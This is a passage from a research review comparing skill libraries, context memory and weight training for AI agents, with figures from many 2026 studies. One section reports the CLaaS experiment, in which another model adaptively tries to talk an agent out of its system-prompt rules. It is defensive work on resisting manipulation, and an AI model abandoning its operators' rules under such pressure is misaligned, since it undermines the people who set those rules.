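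A better model doesn't necessarily write more transferable skills. In *SkillGen*, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, wrote the best skills for one household game. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that records from weaker models produced more transferable skills, perhaps because failures contain more to learn from. Skills based on several models' records did best, with 73.1% accuracy compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on any single model's records, possibly because combining records filters out each model's quirks.

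### Whether newer models still need old skills

We should expect general advice in a skill library to become obsolete sooner than private facts. A skill that reminds a model to check its work should lose value as models get better at checking unprompted. A skill that records the date from which a weather station counts seconds should stay useful, because a new model won't have that date unless it was in the training data.

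Some results fit this. On simulated airline tasks, Opus 5 already succeeded 89.5% of the time, and Recuris's memory raised that by only one point. But high starting scores don't fully explain small gains. On the shop tasks, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash started at 72.4% and 73.5%, yet the same memory added 15.6 points for Opus 5 and 4.8 for Gemini.

Curated skills seem to have stayed useful through one recent model upgrade. In Claude Code, they raised Opus 4.6's score by 15.8 points in the study of 34,000 skills and Opus 4.7's by 18.2 points in SkillsBench. Opus 4.7 scored higher without skills and still gained slightly more from them. The comparison is rough because the tasks weren't identical, and SkillsBench selected tasks where skills made a difference.

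The most direct evidence of skills becoming unnecessary comes from a model that was still in training. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4B model with GRPO. Their method, TrackRL, randomly includes each retrieved skill in some of the attempts in a group and withholds it from the rest. It then estimates two quantities:

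- utility = success rate with the skill − success rate without it
- mastery = success rate without the skill

TrackRL compares attempts at the same task, so a skill for hard tasks doesn't look worse than it is. It deletes a skill when its utility is clearly negative. It retires a general skill when utility is no longer positive and mastery is reliably high, because the model can now succeed without it. On household tasks, mastery for one skill rose from 0.5 to 0.97 while its utility stayed at zero, and TrackRL retired it at training step 39. Another skill still added 7 points after 310 comparisons and stayed in the library.

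Few skills were retired, though, and most of the deleted ones were removed because the library was full and they weren't helping. The model was also being trained on the same tasks that the skills covered. A new commercial model usually hasn't been trained on a particular company's work in this way, so it probably won't make that company's skills unnecessary as directly.

### What a long-term test would have to record

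None of these experiments follows one library through several releases of a model. A test that did would need dated copies of the library and a fixed set of tasks, and it would have to run the old and new models both with and without the library. If s is the success rate, the share of the gain that survives an upgrade is

(s_new, library − s_new, none) / (s_old, library − s_old, none).

*SkillAdam* (2026) uses a simpler retention ratio, based on the two models' scores with the same skills. This is misleading for an upgrade, because a stronger model can raise the ratio even if the skills don't help it. With Qwen's skills in *Work2Skill*, Qwen scored 12.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 39.1%, a ratio of 3.1. If the skills had had no effect on GPT-5.5, the ratio would still have been 1.9, because GPT-5.5 scored 23.4% without them. The test should also include a library that the new model writes for itself,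 with its cost, since that is the developer's main alternative to keeping the old one.

Success rates alone wouldn't explain why a library had lost value. For each run, the test should record which skills the harness offered, which ones the agent opened and whether it followed them. The *Skill-Use* (2026) benchmark scores opening a skill and following it separately. The test should also record changes to outside software and how much maintenance the library required, so that researchers can distinguish a broken script from a skill the model no longer needs.

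Dong and colleagues plan to record much of this for 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in four harnesses. They published the design before they had any results. They intend to add new models as companies release them, which could make the benchmark a long-term test. So far it has only four tasks.

Measuring individual skills would take far more data. Suppose a skill raises success from about 50% by 7 points, like the one that TrackRL kept. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

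2.8² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.07² = 800

independent attempts with the skill and 800 without it. An agent that needed the skill once a day would take more than four years to provide them, and its user would have to do without the skill half the time. Comparing attempts at the same task reduces the number somewhat. For most skills, though, a developer would have to replay saved tasks in bulk after each upgrade, or test related skills as a group.

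## What files cannot hold

A frozen model couldn't do everything with a library even if the files never went stale and the agent always found the right one. The limits depend on whether the file is code or text. A computer runs stored code outside the network, so the code can do jobs that networks do badly, such as adding up a million temperature readings without error. Stored instructions work only through the model that reads them, so they can change which of its possible behaviours it produces but can't add one that its weights don't allow.

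Theorists disagree about how much a frozen model can do when only its input text changes, and some of their results seem to conflict.

### Anything computable, one step at a time

The most optimistic result comes from *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023), which gave a frozen model a memory it could read and write and proved that the combination can carry out any computation that any computer can. Without such a memory, a language model that reads a limited amount of text and always gives the same reply to the same text can't run every algorithm, because it can receive only a finite number of different inputs.

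The proof has Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B imitate a small Turing machine, which has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time and a table of rules. This machine has 15 states and two symbols, and with the right starting tape it can imitate any other computer. In state A, for example, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then switches to state B if the symbol was a 0 or stays in state A if it was a 1. At each step, a simple program fetches the prompt for the current state from memory, inserts the symbol under the head and sends the prompt to the model. The model replies with what to write, which way to move and which prompt comes next, and the program saves all this in memory. Only 29 prompts can come up, so Schuurmans ran every one and checked the reply.

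The theorem assumes unlimited memory, a model that never varies its answers, and that somebody has already put the right program on the tape. Because of that last assumption, it has little bearing on practical skill. The model contributes only a table of 29 rules, which a few lines of ordinary code could replace. Even so, in 2023 Schuurmans found the model's behaviour "brittle", failed with some other models, and couldn't get reliable answers to instructions with an "else" branch. Today's models should find such rules easy, but following a program is a different ability from working out which program to write. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) showed that a model can do without the external memory if its chain of reasoning can be unlimited in length, but somebody still has to supply the right program.

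The theorem does rule out the claim that no file could match retraining. A retrained model's weights are numbers, and its output is calculated from them. A frozen model with unlimited memory could keep those numbers in a file and do the calculation step by step. This would be extremely slow, since a model with eight billion weights does about 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token. A harness could more sensibly run the retrained model as an ordinary program. Either way, somebody has to train that model first, so the file stores the result of training without replacing it.

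### What a prompt leaves unchanged

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, examined what text in the context can do inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers rely on attention, which controls how much the processing of each token draws on the others. Suppose an attention head gives three words of the user's text weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prompt placed in front of the text takes some of the attention for itself. If it takes half, the three weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first word still gets twice as much as the second. In general, if the prompt takes a share a, the head's output changes from t to

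(1 − a)t + ap,

where p comes only from the prompt. Retraining can change the ratios between the words, but the prompt can't.

This is exact only for the first layer of the network. Later layers receive altered inputs, so a prompt can indirectly change what they attend to. Petrov and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors in front of the input at every layer. Prefix-tuning can do everything a text prompt can do and more.

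A one-layer model trained to sort digits in ascending order did so with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights for descending order gave 85% accuracy, while the best trained prefix gave 0%. Prefixes did much better at bringing out abilities that a model already had. Another small model had learned to sort up, sort down, add one or add two, and chose among these at random. A prefix for any one of the four raised its accuracy on that task from about 25% to at least 90%. In a deeper model, a prefix even combined two of them, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy, but a prefix for counting how often each number appeared reached only 1%. In a four-layer model, a LoRA add-on learned to count with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained values scored 0%.

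One line of stored code could sort the digits in descending order or count the repeats perfectly, so the limit that Petrov and colleagues found applies to instructions but not to scripts. It is also unclear how often the limit matters in practice. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their results hold for large models, which have far more abilities to combine than these toy models, including general ones such as following a written procedure. Few office tasks seem likely to need a wholly new ability.

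Treating a prompt as evidence leads to a similar limit. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict flips of coins with randomly chosen biases. They could use a prompt to adapt a network to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, because the prompt can supply enough evidence to identify that coin. But when half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%, no prompt could fully adapt the network to the mixture, though retraining the weights could. After ten heads in a row from a coin in this mixture, the right forecast for heads on the next flip is 80%, because the coin almost certainly belongs to the second group. An ideal predictor trained on all possible coins would forecast 92% without a prompt, since some coins nearly always land heads. With a prompt of 50 heads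 and 50 tails before those ten heads, the same predictor would forecast only 54%.

Unlike these networks, a language model can read a file that describes the two groups of coins in English, but it still has to know how to reason from the description. Genewein and colleagues expect prompting to fall short on tasks that are "substantially" new, but admit it is hard to say what counts as new for a model trained on so much text.

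### Theorems about longer prompts

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed transformer can solve every task with the help of ordinary text prompts of manageable length. Part of the proof is a counting argument. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are about Tᵐ prompts of length m and Tᴸ possible answers of length L, so if the prompt is much shorter than the answer, there are too few prompts to bring out every answer. A longer prompt can carry more information, but if it is extremely long, its tokens drown out the question, and the model tends to give the same answer to any question of the same length that ends in the same token. Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

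These are worst-case results. Hardly anyone needs a prompt that can produce every possible string, and an agent that loads its skills in stages can keep its context short. Another of their worst-case theorems gives a number of test tasks that is enough to guarantee that the measured success rate of every prompt up to a given length is close to its true rate. For prompts of 2,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, guaranteeing a match within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 18 million tasks. In practice, developers have found useful skills of that length with a few dozen tasks, though some of those skills turned out to be flukes.

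Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that with the right soft prompt, even a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class. A soft prompt is a list of numerical vectors instead of words. In their proof, each vector encodes a sample point and the function's value there, and the network computes its output by averaging the values at points near the input. In effect, the prompt is a lookup table that contains all the knowledge, and the network only reads it. The result is compatible with Petrov and colleagues' finding, though it may sound like the opposite, because looking up a value doesn't require the network to process its input in a new way.

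Lookup tables get big quickly. For a function of eight variables that is only roughly smooth, Hsu and Lai's formula implies that halving the squared error takes a prompt about 32 times as long. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of question-and-answer pairs a transformer can reliably learn from a soft prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. An agent can't write a soft prompt as ordinary text, so we can learn little from these results about the skills in today's libraries.

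### How much has to be stored

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare context and weights in bits. Suppose a model answers a series of questions with a set of documents D in its context, and a developer wants to replace the documents with something fixed, S, such as retrained weights or a short summary. Let Ŷ be the answers the model gave with the documents. Under their storage-budget theorem, the total expected divergence between the old answers and the new ones is at least

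I(Ŷ; D) − I(S; D).

The first term is how much information the answers contain about the documents, and the second is how much of that information S keeps. If the answers depend on 50,000 bits of detail from a price list and S keeps only 30,000, the new answers must diverge by at least 20,000 bits over the whole series. The theorem holds for any model and any way of reading S, as long as nobody used the sampled answers to build S.

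Written skills are more likely than weights to run into this limit. A 2,000-token skill drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can hold at most about 33,000 bits, while eight billion 16-bit weights have room for 128 billion. But the agent can keep the whole price list in a file, open it when needed, and add more files as its work grows. The weights have a fixed capacity, so anything new has to share space with everything the model learned before. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a model with enough room may still learn the price list badly.

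The learning-curve condition in the same paper concerns the number of examples. Let L_A(N) be the average loss on new questions when the context memory has N examples, and L_B(n) the loss after training on n examples. Training is better exactly when

L_B(n) < L_A(N).

This is true almost by definition. Once the context window is full, each new example replaces an old one, so L_A stops falling, while L_B can keep falling. Chlon and Huang tested this on a small transformer that had learned to solve regression problems from examples. With a window of eight examples, retraining worked better once there were 128 examples to learn from. With a window of 16, it took 256. When all the examples fitted in the window, using the context worked better.

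They found a similar crossover when predicting air pressure on the surface of wing sections. One method compared each new design with stored ones, and the other was a small network trained from scratch on the same designs. The comparison method improved steadily, from 4.96 bits per pressure value with four designs to 3.30 with 512. The network overtook it between 32 and 128 designs, and at 128 the network needed 2.34 bits while the comparison method needed 3.65.

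In these comparisons, the examples and the questions come from the same source. The flat part of the curve also depends on the model seeing only the examples in its window. An agent that can search its files could find the one record it needs among a million, so its curve might not flatten on questions that a single record can answer. But no stored record gives the pressure on a new wing, because that depends on a pattern across many designs. For the regression problems, an agent could write a short program to fit a formula to all the examples at once. For wings or camera images, nobody knows a suitable formula in advance, and the practical approach is usually to train a neural network.

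### Programs and trained policies in robots

Robots need the kind of knowledge Patel illustrated with the saxophone. Nobody can write down how the pixels in a picture of a wine glass should turn into movements of a robot's fingers. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) divides the field mainly by whether developers ship trained weights or programs. In the first approach, a network called a vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In the second, a language model writes a program that calls functions for finding an object, choosing a grasp or closing the gripper.

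A vision-language-action model (VLA) can learn small adjustments from demonstrations that nobody has put into words, but its mistakes are as hard to trace as any other neural network's. A program contains decisions that somebody can state and correct, such as what to pick up first, where to grip it and when to give up. However, the program is limited by the functions it calls. If its object-detection function can't detect clear glass, better instructions for gripping won't help much.

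Jena and colleagues counted five meanings of "skill" in robotics and found that only skills stored as code improve from experience without retraining. Most stored skills don't improve this way. The robot maker Unitree runs an online store where owners can download movements for their robots, but each download is a recording that plays back the same way every time. None of the skills on sale can adjust a robot's grip to each piece of fruit, which is necessary to pick it without bruising it.

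*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents that write code for robots, describes ASPIRE, one of the systems that do improve their own programs. While a program runs, ASPIRE records each call to a perception or movement function, with camera images from just before and after. The agent searches this record for the call that went wrong, rewrites the program and runs it again. If the repair works, the agent saves what it learned in a library for agents working on other tasks.

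Li and colleagues illustrate the process with a made-up robot lifting a moka pot. The gripper closes on empty air beside the handle, and the images show that the program aimed at the centre of the pot. The agent changes the target to the handle, tries the program from 50 starting positions and writes a note about the fix. A file can hold an instruction about movement such as "aim for the handle", but the robot still needs a trained network to recognize the handle in an image.

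On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated handling tasks, ASPIRE's recording system and library together raised the success rate from 14% to 62%. Searching through variations of the programs added another ten points. The first gain doesn't separate the library's effect, so much of it may have come from better debugging. *SEAR* measured the library's effect separately and found a gain of 12 points on robot tasks of medium difficulty.

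According to Li and colleagues, programs tend to do better than end-to-end trained policies when the structure of a task changes, and on several kinds of long task. Reported success rates for agents like ASPIRE are much higher than the published scores of such policies on benchmarks that alter familiar tasks. But these agents can also rerun and repair their programs, so the comparison isn't only between code and weights.

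Many systems combine programs with trained networks. The programs often use these networks to find objects, and some now also call trained policies for movements. In Harness VLA, a language model plans the task and chooses one call at a time, either to an ordinary movement function or to a frozen VLA, and it sees the result before choosing the next. The plan can then change without retraining, while the VLA handles movements that are hard to program. Programs that pass their tests can also produce example movements for training new policies, which transfers knowledge from code to weights.

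An agent that saves only successful programs needs a reliable way to recognize success, which is harder in robotics than in software. On the FailBench benchmark, the best of 13 automatic judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 when deciding whether a robot had succeeded. If a judge were right 77% of the time about both working and faulty programs, and 30% of an agent's programs worked, about 41% of the programs it approved would be faulty. More trials and better sensors can reduce that share, but they take robot time, which agents writing ordinary software mostly don't need.

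### When memory overrides the images

Training an expectation into a model that reads images can also make it worse at seeing what is there. *Prior-as-Skill* tested this with sequences of picture cards showing the steps of a task. Some sequences departed from the task's normal order, as when a cook swaps two steps. The model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had to say which of two neighbouring steps came first in that particular sequence. Sometimes it saw all six cards. Other times it saw only two or none, and then it usually had to rely on the normal order.

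The researchers' own method, PriorSplit, keeps the usual order outside the model as a set of counts. If step X came before step Y in k of n training sequences, it estimates the chance that X comes first as

(k + 1)/(n + 2),

so eight out of ten gives 75%. The program asks the model whether each of the two steps is in view. If both are, the model answers from the images, and otherwise the counts decide. The table gives accuracy in percent.

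| Where the usual order is kept | Two cards or none shown | All cards shown, unusual order |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nowhere (model trained to read the cards) | 51.1 | 98.3 |
| In the weights that read the images | 69.1 | 83.8 |
| In the prompt of the card-reading model | 68.4 | 90.9 |
| In outside counts, with a check for what is in view | 73.5 | 96.5 |

Training the usual order into the weights helped when cards were missing, but lowered the score by 14.5 points when the images contradicted that order. Counts kept outside the weights helped more and did much less damage. But they still interfered when the model read them in its prompt, so moving the knowledge out of the weights wasn't enough by itself. A version of the model that hadn't been trained to read the cards got only 9.1% of the unusual sequences right with the counts in its prompt, compared with 52.6% when the program decided which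 source to use. As before, text can influence everything the model does next, while a program can ignore the counts when they aren't needed.

The results on real videos of people assembling and operating equipment are similar but rest on less evidence. When the steps came in an unusual order, PriorSplit answered 93.0% of questions correctly, compared with 86.6% for the model with the order in its weights, but the test had only 67 questions. The researchers had also labeled each frame with its step, which made the images easier to read.

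PriorSplit needs only new counts for a new task. On three tasks that the model hadn't trained on, PriorSplit reached 78.0% with no cards in view, while the card-reading model alone scored 51.2%, which is close to guessing. But knowing the usual order didn't always help an agent act. When PriorSplit supplied hints about the next step in the household game ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% when the hints came from the card-reading model alone. PriorSplit did save a lot of computation there, because it used the model for only 8.7% of steps.

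## Context, weights and both, tested side by side

PriorSplit did well because it divided the work between trained weights and counts kept outside them. Hou and colleagues want agents to divide their learning similarly between the context (with the files that feed it) and the weights.

People who call the two channels complementary can mean different things by it. Let S₀ be the score of a frozen model with no stored experience, S_C its score with experience in context, S_W its score after training, and S_CW its score with both. The weaker claim is that S_CW is the highest of the four. The stronger claim is that each channel makes the other more useful, so that

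S_CW − S_C − S_W + S₀

is positive. If it is negative, the gains overlap, and a developer who already has one channel gets less than expected from adding the other.

Most of the earlier experiments can't show whether an agent gains most from changes to its context, its weights or both. The comparison of GEPA with GRPO tested context changes against weight changes, while SKILL0 and SKALD were attempts to make the skill files unnecessary.

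### One model and 109 tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports all four scores for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The model was given four streams of tasks: 22 bugs in xarray (a Python library for scientific data), 21 AppWorld tasks centred on a file system, 22 measuring tasks in a simulated laboratory called ScienceWorld, and 44 faulty queries to a financial database. The tasks in each stream were related, so what the agent learned about the code, apps or database on one task could help with the next.

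The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from them and made at least one more round of attempts for practice. Because the scored attempts came first, the results measure how much the earlier tasks helped with a new one. The researchers ran every version on five orderings of the tasks.

For learning in context, they kept raw transcripts of past attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. The agent saved either the best attempt from every round, even if it failed, or only successful attempts. When the space was full, it either dropped the oldest transcripts or stopped adding new ones. For learning in weights, they trained a LoRA add-on with either GRPO or SDPO, a form of self-distillation. In SDPO, a teacher copy of the model sees a successful attempt at the same task, or the feedback on a failure, and the student learns to match the teacher's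 predictions. Combining five context settings (four storage policies and none) with three weight settings (GRPO, SDPO and none) gives fifteen versions, including a baseline that never learns.

The table gives success rates in percent. The context rows use the policy with the best average, which kept only successes and stopped adding when full.

| What changes | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Average |
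|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights, by SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Transcripts alone added 20.6 points, GRPO alone added 8.2, and the two together added 22.8. The combination had the best average, so the weaker claim holds, but the stronger one doesn't because the expression above averages −6.0 and is negative in all four environments.

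Even the last 2.2 points are uncertain, because the effect of adding GRPO to the best context policy ranged from −0.6 to +6.7 points across the five orderings. GRPO helped more reliably when the agent managed its context badly. With the policy that kept failures as well as successes and stopped adding when full, GRPO raised the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and ordering. But keeping only successes would have raised the average to 49.4% without any training.

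Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested two larger sets, 32 bugs in the scikit-learn library and 64 queries to a toxicology database, each in a single order. GRPO added 6.4 and 4.3 points to the best context policy on these sets, which is some evidence that training matters more as the stream gets longer.

### Fewer lookups and skipped checks

In the run records, an agent with transcripts in its context searched the code and surveyed its surroundings less often, and on AppWorld it almost stopped consulting the documentation, probably because it had already seen in the transcripts how these things worked. GRPO alone left those habits much the same.

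The agent also began skipping steps it still needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. In one AppWorld task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. It found the three roommates, asked each for $31.25 and submitted. The correct share was $29.75, while $31.25 is a quarter of $125. The agent had already seen two other versions of this task, so it may have carried the figure over from one of them.

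With GRPO added, the agent still made few lookups but went back to checking its work. It queried the database more often before submitting and more often reran the same test after changing the code. On the electricity bill, it worked out 119/4, sent the requests and read them back before finishing. All 16 attempts succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 with transcripts alone. This makes sense because a transcript gives the agent a short route that worked once, while GRPO makes that route less likely whenever it leads to a worse result than the other attempts.

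But the checks can't explain the whole improvement. Only seven of those 16 attempts read anything back, so at least nine succeeded without doing so. In another task, which asked for loans grouped by card type, the grader required the rows in an order the instructions didn't mention. Every version failed all 16 attempts, even the versions that always queried the database first. Mirtaheri and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that the checks caused the improvement, and suggest experiments that would force or prevent the checks.

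They also retested some finished agents on tasks the agents had already seen, with either the transcripts or the add-on removed. One xarray agent solved 43.8% of these tasks with both, 32.1% with only the add-on and 23.6% with only the transcripts. On AppWorld, the add-on alone did worse than the original model. Training with transcripts in context can evidently produce weights that depend on them, much as training with skill files always present did in the SKILL0 experiments.

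### How far the result reaches

Several features of this study favour context. The 21 AppWorld tasks are seven templates in three versions each, which suits an agent that copies from past work. The streams are short, and GRPO trained on only 704 attempts (32 at each of 22 tasks), while the GRPO runs in the GEPA comparison used 24,000. The researchers also trained only an add-on, not the full set of weights. The study therefore tests how well training works as a quick way to adapt, and gives little evidence about what a long training run could achieve.

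Other features of the experiment may favour weights. A model larger than 9B might learn more from the same transcripts and skip fewer checks. Raw transcripts also fill the context quickly. When the agent kept the best attempt from every round, it had room for only three to six of the 21 earlier xarray tasks. A library of short skills could have covered all of them, but the researchers left out summaries and retrieval to measure the effect of experience by itself. The result therefore supports keeping experience outside the weights more than it supports skill libraries.

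The versions didn't use equal amounts of computation either. GRPO took eight training steps per task, and SDPO took three steps but had an extra round of attempts.

### Different kinds of change

Context might do worse when the tasks change. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues tested this in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). They ran eight methods through a series of stages, mostly on Qwen3-8B, and after each stage tested the model on the earlier and later ones. GEPA and ACE changed only the text given to the model. Four methods, including GRPO and SDFT, trained all the weights. SDFT is a form of self-distillation that uses the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher. The other two methods compressed context into small trained components or temporary changes to the weights.

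The first series went from tool use to finance questions to biology. GEPA quickly improved on finance by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage because it kept rewriting a single prompt. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. A skill library would have kept the finance advice in its own file, so this result is not a clear win for weights.

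The second series used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA learned the new facts best, reaching an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the right answer) of 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on them fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained only 1.6 points on average on the new facts, but it was the only weight-training method that didn't improve on one kind of fact while getting worse on the other. All of these scores are poor. An agent could avoid most of the problem by looking up the current page, but none of the eight methods included a searchable store of pages.

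In the third series, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It started at about 50%, no better than chance. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on them. Each report contains very little useful signal, so a method has to combine hints from many. GEPA wrote general advice on financial analysis, which didn't help with later years.

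The last series consisted of chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32B model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training on a stronger agent's transcripts raised an 8B model's success from 0% to 40.0%. These gains don't show which method helped more, because the models and the sources of experience were different.

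Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings and that the right method depends on how the world is changing. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first applies only to a single prompt or playbook that the agent keeps rewriting, which is a weak form of external store.

### Rules the model already had

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest advantage for updating weights. Its agent, running on Qwen3-8B, had to obey several complicated rules in its system prompt while another model tried to talk it out of them, adapting as the agent improved. As the agent went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, a background process trained a LoRA add-on, using each record several times before discarding it.

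In the final test, the unchanged model resisted 27.2% of attacks. The model resisted 24.1% with examples from earlier scenarios in its context and 75.2% after training with SDPO. Some of the gain from SDPO may reflect familiarity, because the test included scenarios the model had trained on. On groups it hadn't yet reached, the model resisted 28.3% of attacks with examples and 61.2% with SDPO, so most of SDPO's advantage over examples carried over to new attacks.

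This is consistent with the results from the four task streams. An agent that has never seen a database lacks information that a transcript can supply. Here the agent had the rules from the start but failed to follow them under pressure, so adding more text was unlikely to help.

SDPO was the best of three training methods in this experiment, but in the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues it left Qwen3.5-9B slightly worse than no training at all. One possible reason is that Fallah and colleagues could keep a record in use for up to 50 updates, whereas SDPO took only three steps per task in the other study. A poor result for "weights" may therefore reflect only the training recipe used.

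### Finding the bottleneck

In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let the whole harness change, including the number of searches allowed, how many documents come back and what happens after an error. Their method trains the model briefly with the current harness, then searches for a better harness for the updated model, and repeats. They compared this with changing only the model or only the harness, and with a version that could rewrite the prompts but not the rest of the harness. The figures are percentages of correct answers from 2B and 4B models.

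| Task | Harness only | Weights only | Prompts and weights | Harness and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 38.3 | 38.3 | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.4 | 15.4 | 17.9 | 24.8 |
| Chess puzzles | 19.8 | 22.2 | 25.7 | 29.8 |

On search questions, the original harness returned one short passage and allowed only two turns. A better harness raised the share of runs that found a document containing the answer from 26.9% to 60.6%. Changing the harness alone matched training alone with about 6% as many attempts. Training was better at teaching the model to pick the answer out of a document it had found, so the two methods fixed different problems.

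In mathematics, about 96% of the model's responses hit the length limit before giving an answer, and no harness could prevent this. Training cut the figure to 31%. After the first short round of training, changes to the harness also began to help.

These mathematics scores support the stronger claim about complementarity, whatever the starting score S₀ was. Because S₀ can't be below zero, the expression is at least 24.8 − 0.4 − 15.4, or 9 points. The order of the work mattered too. When Kim and colleagues did all the training first and all the harness changes afterwards, the model reached only 15.6%, barely more than with training alone.

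The researchers reported each method's best score on the test questions, which makes every figure look somewhat too good, and the mathematics test had only 60 problems. Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model, also wrote the harnesses, so a 2B model working inside them is getting outside help, and this isn't evidence about what an agent can store for itself.

### When the two fall out of step

In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) replaced the outside expert with a second 9B model and trained it to write harnesses while the first learned to do the tasks. On ALFWorld, the pair reached 97.0%, compared with 89.5% from training only the first model and 80.5% from improving only the harness.

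In a simpler version, the researchers trained the two models in long alternating phases. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%. To find out why, they tested the same saved harness with an earlier and a later version of the model. It lowered the earlier version's success by 4 points and the later version's by 17. The later version was also much worse without any harness, succeeding 48.0% of the time compared with 82.5% for the earlier one.

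In one task, the agent had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The harness looked for the agent's last action under the wrong name, so it never registered that the sponge was clean and kept telling the agent to clean it. The earlier model ignored or worked around this and finished in 14 turns. The later model also finished in 14 turns without the harness, but ran out of time after 50 turns with it.

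A developer who retrains a model but keeps an old skill library could have the same problem. Training the model and library together doesn't solve it on its own. Without the measures Wu and colleagues used to coordinate the updates, joint training reached 88.5%, no better than training the weights alone.

### A library that grows during training

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied joint training to an actual skill library. Each skill lists when it applies and what an agent following it should visibly do. After each task, the program checks whether the agent met those criteria and whether it succeeded. A skill may be too loose if the agent met its criteria but failed, and too strict if the agent broke them but succeeded. The program accepts a revision only if the new criteria predict success at least as well as the old ones on earlier records. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning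 trains the agent, a 7B model, with the skills in its context.

The agent succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 85.9% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% after plain GRPO. Ma and colleagues then kept the trained weights fixed and changed only the library on ALFWorld:

| Library at test time | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.6 |
| The one that training started with | 89.0 |
| The one that developed during training | 95.3 |

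When the library was removed, the trained model did about as well as the one trained with plain GRPO, so Skill-V lost nearly all of its lead. This is the best evidence so far that a library can still be useful after a lot of training, though part of the drop may come from removing skills the model was trained to use.

Maintaining the library mattered more than growing it. Adding skills without revising them gave 68.8%, which was worse than leaving the original library alone (73.4%). Skill-V's final library had about 200 entries. A rival system, Skill1, kept 5,000 and did slightly better on ALFWorld, at 97.5%, but worse on WebShop, at 82.9%. Skill-V also used a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to remove retrieved skills that didn't suit the task. Without this filtering, success on ALFWorld fell to 89.1%.

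### Memory in temporary weights

An agent can also train itself in the middle of a task. In TMEM, the method that Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, propose, the agent works until its context reaches a set limit. It then writes questions and answers about what has happened, trains a small LoRA add-on on them, clears the context and carries on. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and Δₜ the add-on at step t, the agent acts according to

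π_{θ₀+Δₜ}(action | c).

The original weights stay fixed during the episode, while the add-on builds up from one round of writing to the next.

On LongMemEval-S, a test of memory for long conversations, an 8B model reached an F1 score of 41.9 with TMEM and 31.7 with a running summary, the best text-based memory. On LoCoMo, the other conversation test, a 4B model scored about the same with TMEM (25.72) as with retrieved notes (25.66). When the agent had to answer four questions in one long search, TMEM led by 26.7 to 24.8 with the 4B model. Reinforcement learning that rewarded useful questions and answers widened this lead to 4.3 points.

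On the long conversations, TMEM took 6.6 seconds per episode, compared with 15.3 for retrieval and 5.1 for summaries. It needed nearly twice as much graphics memory as either.

Before training its weights on its experience, an agent still has to turn that experience into useful text. When the 4B model trained on the raw conversation instead of questions and answers, its score on LongMemEval-S fell from 41.2 to 10.4. These tests mostly measured recall of facts, so they don't show whether an agent could learn a procedure this way.

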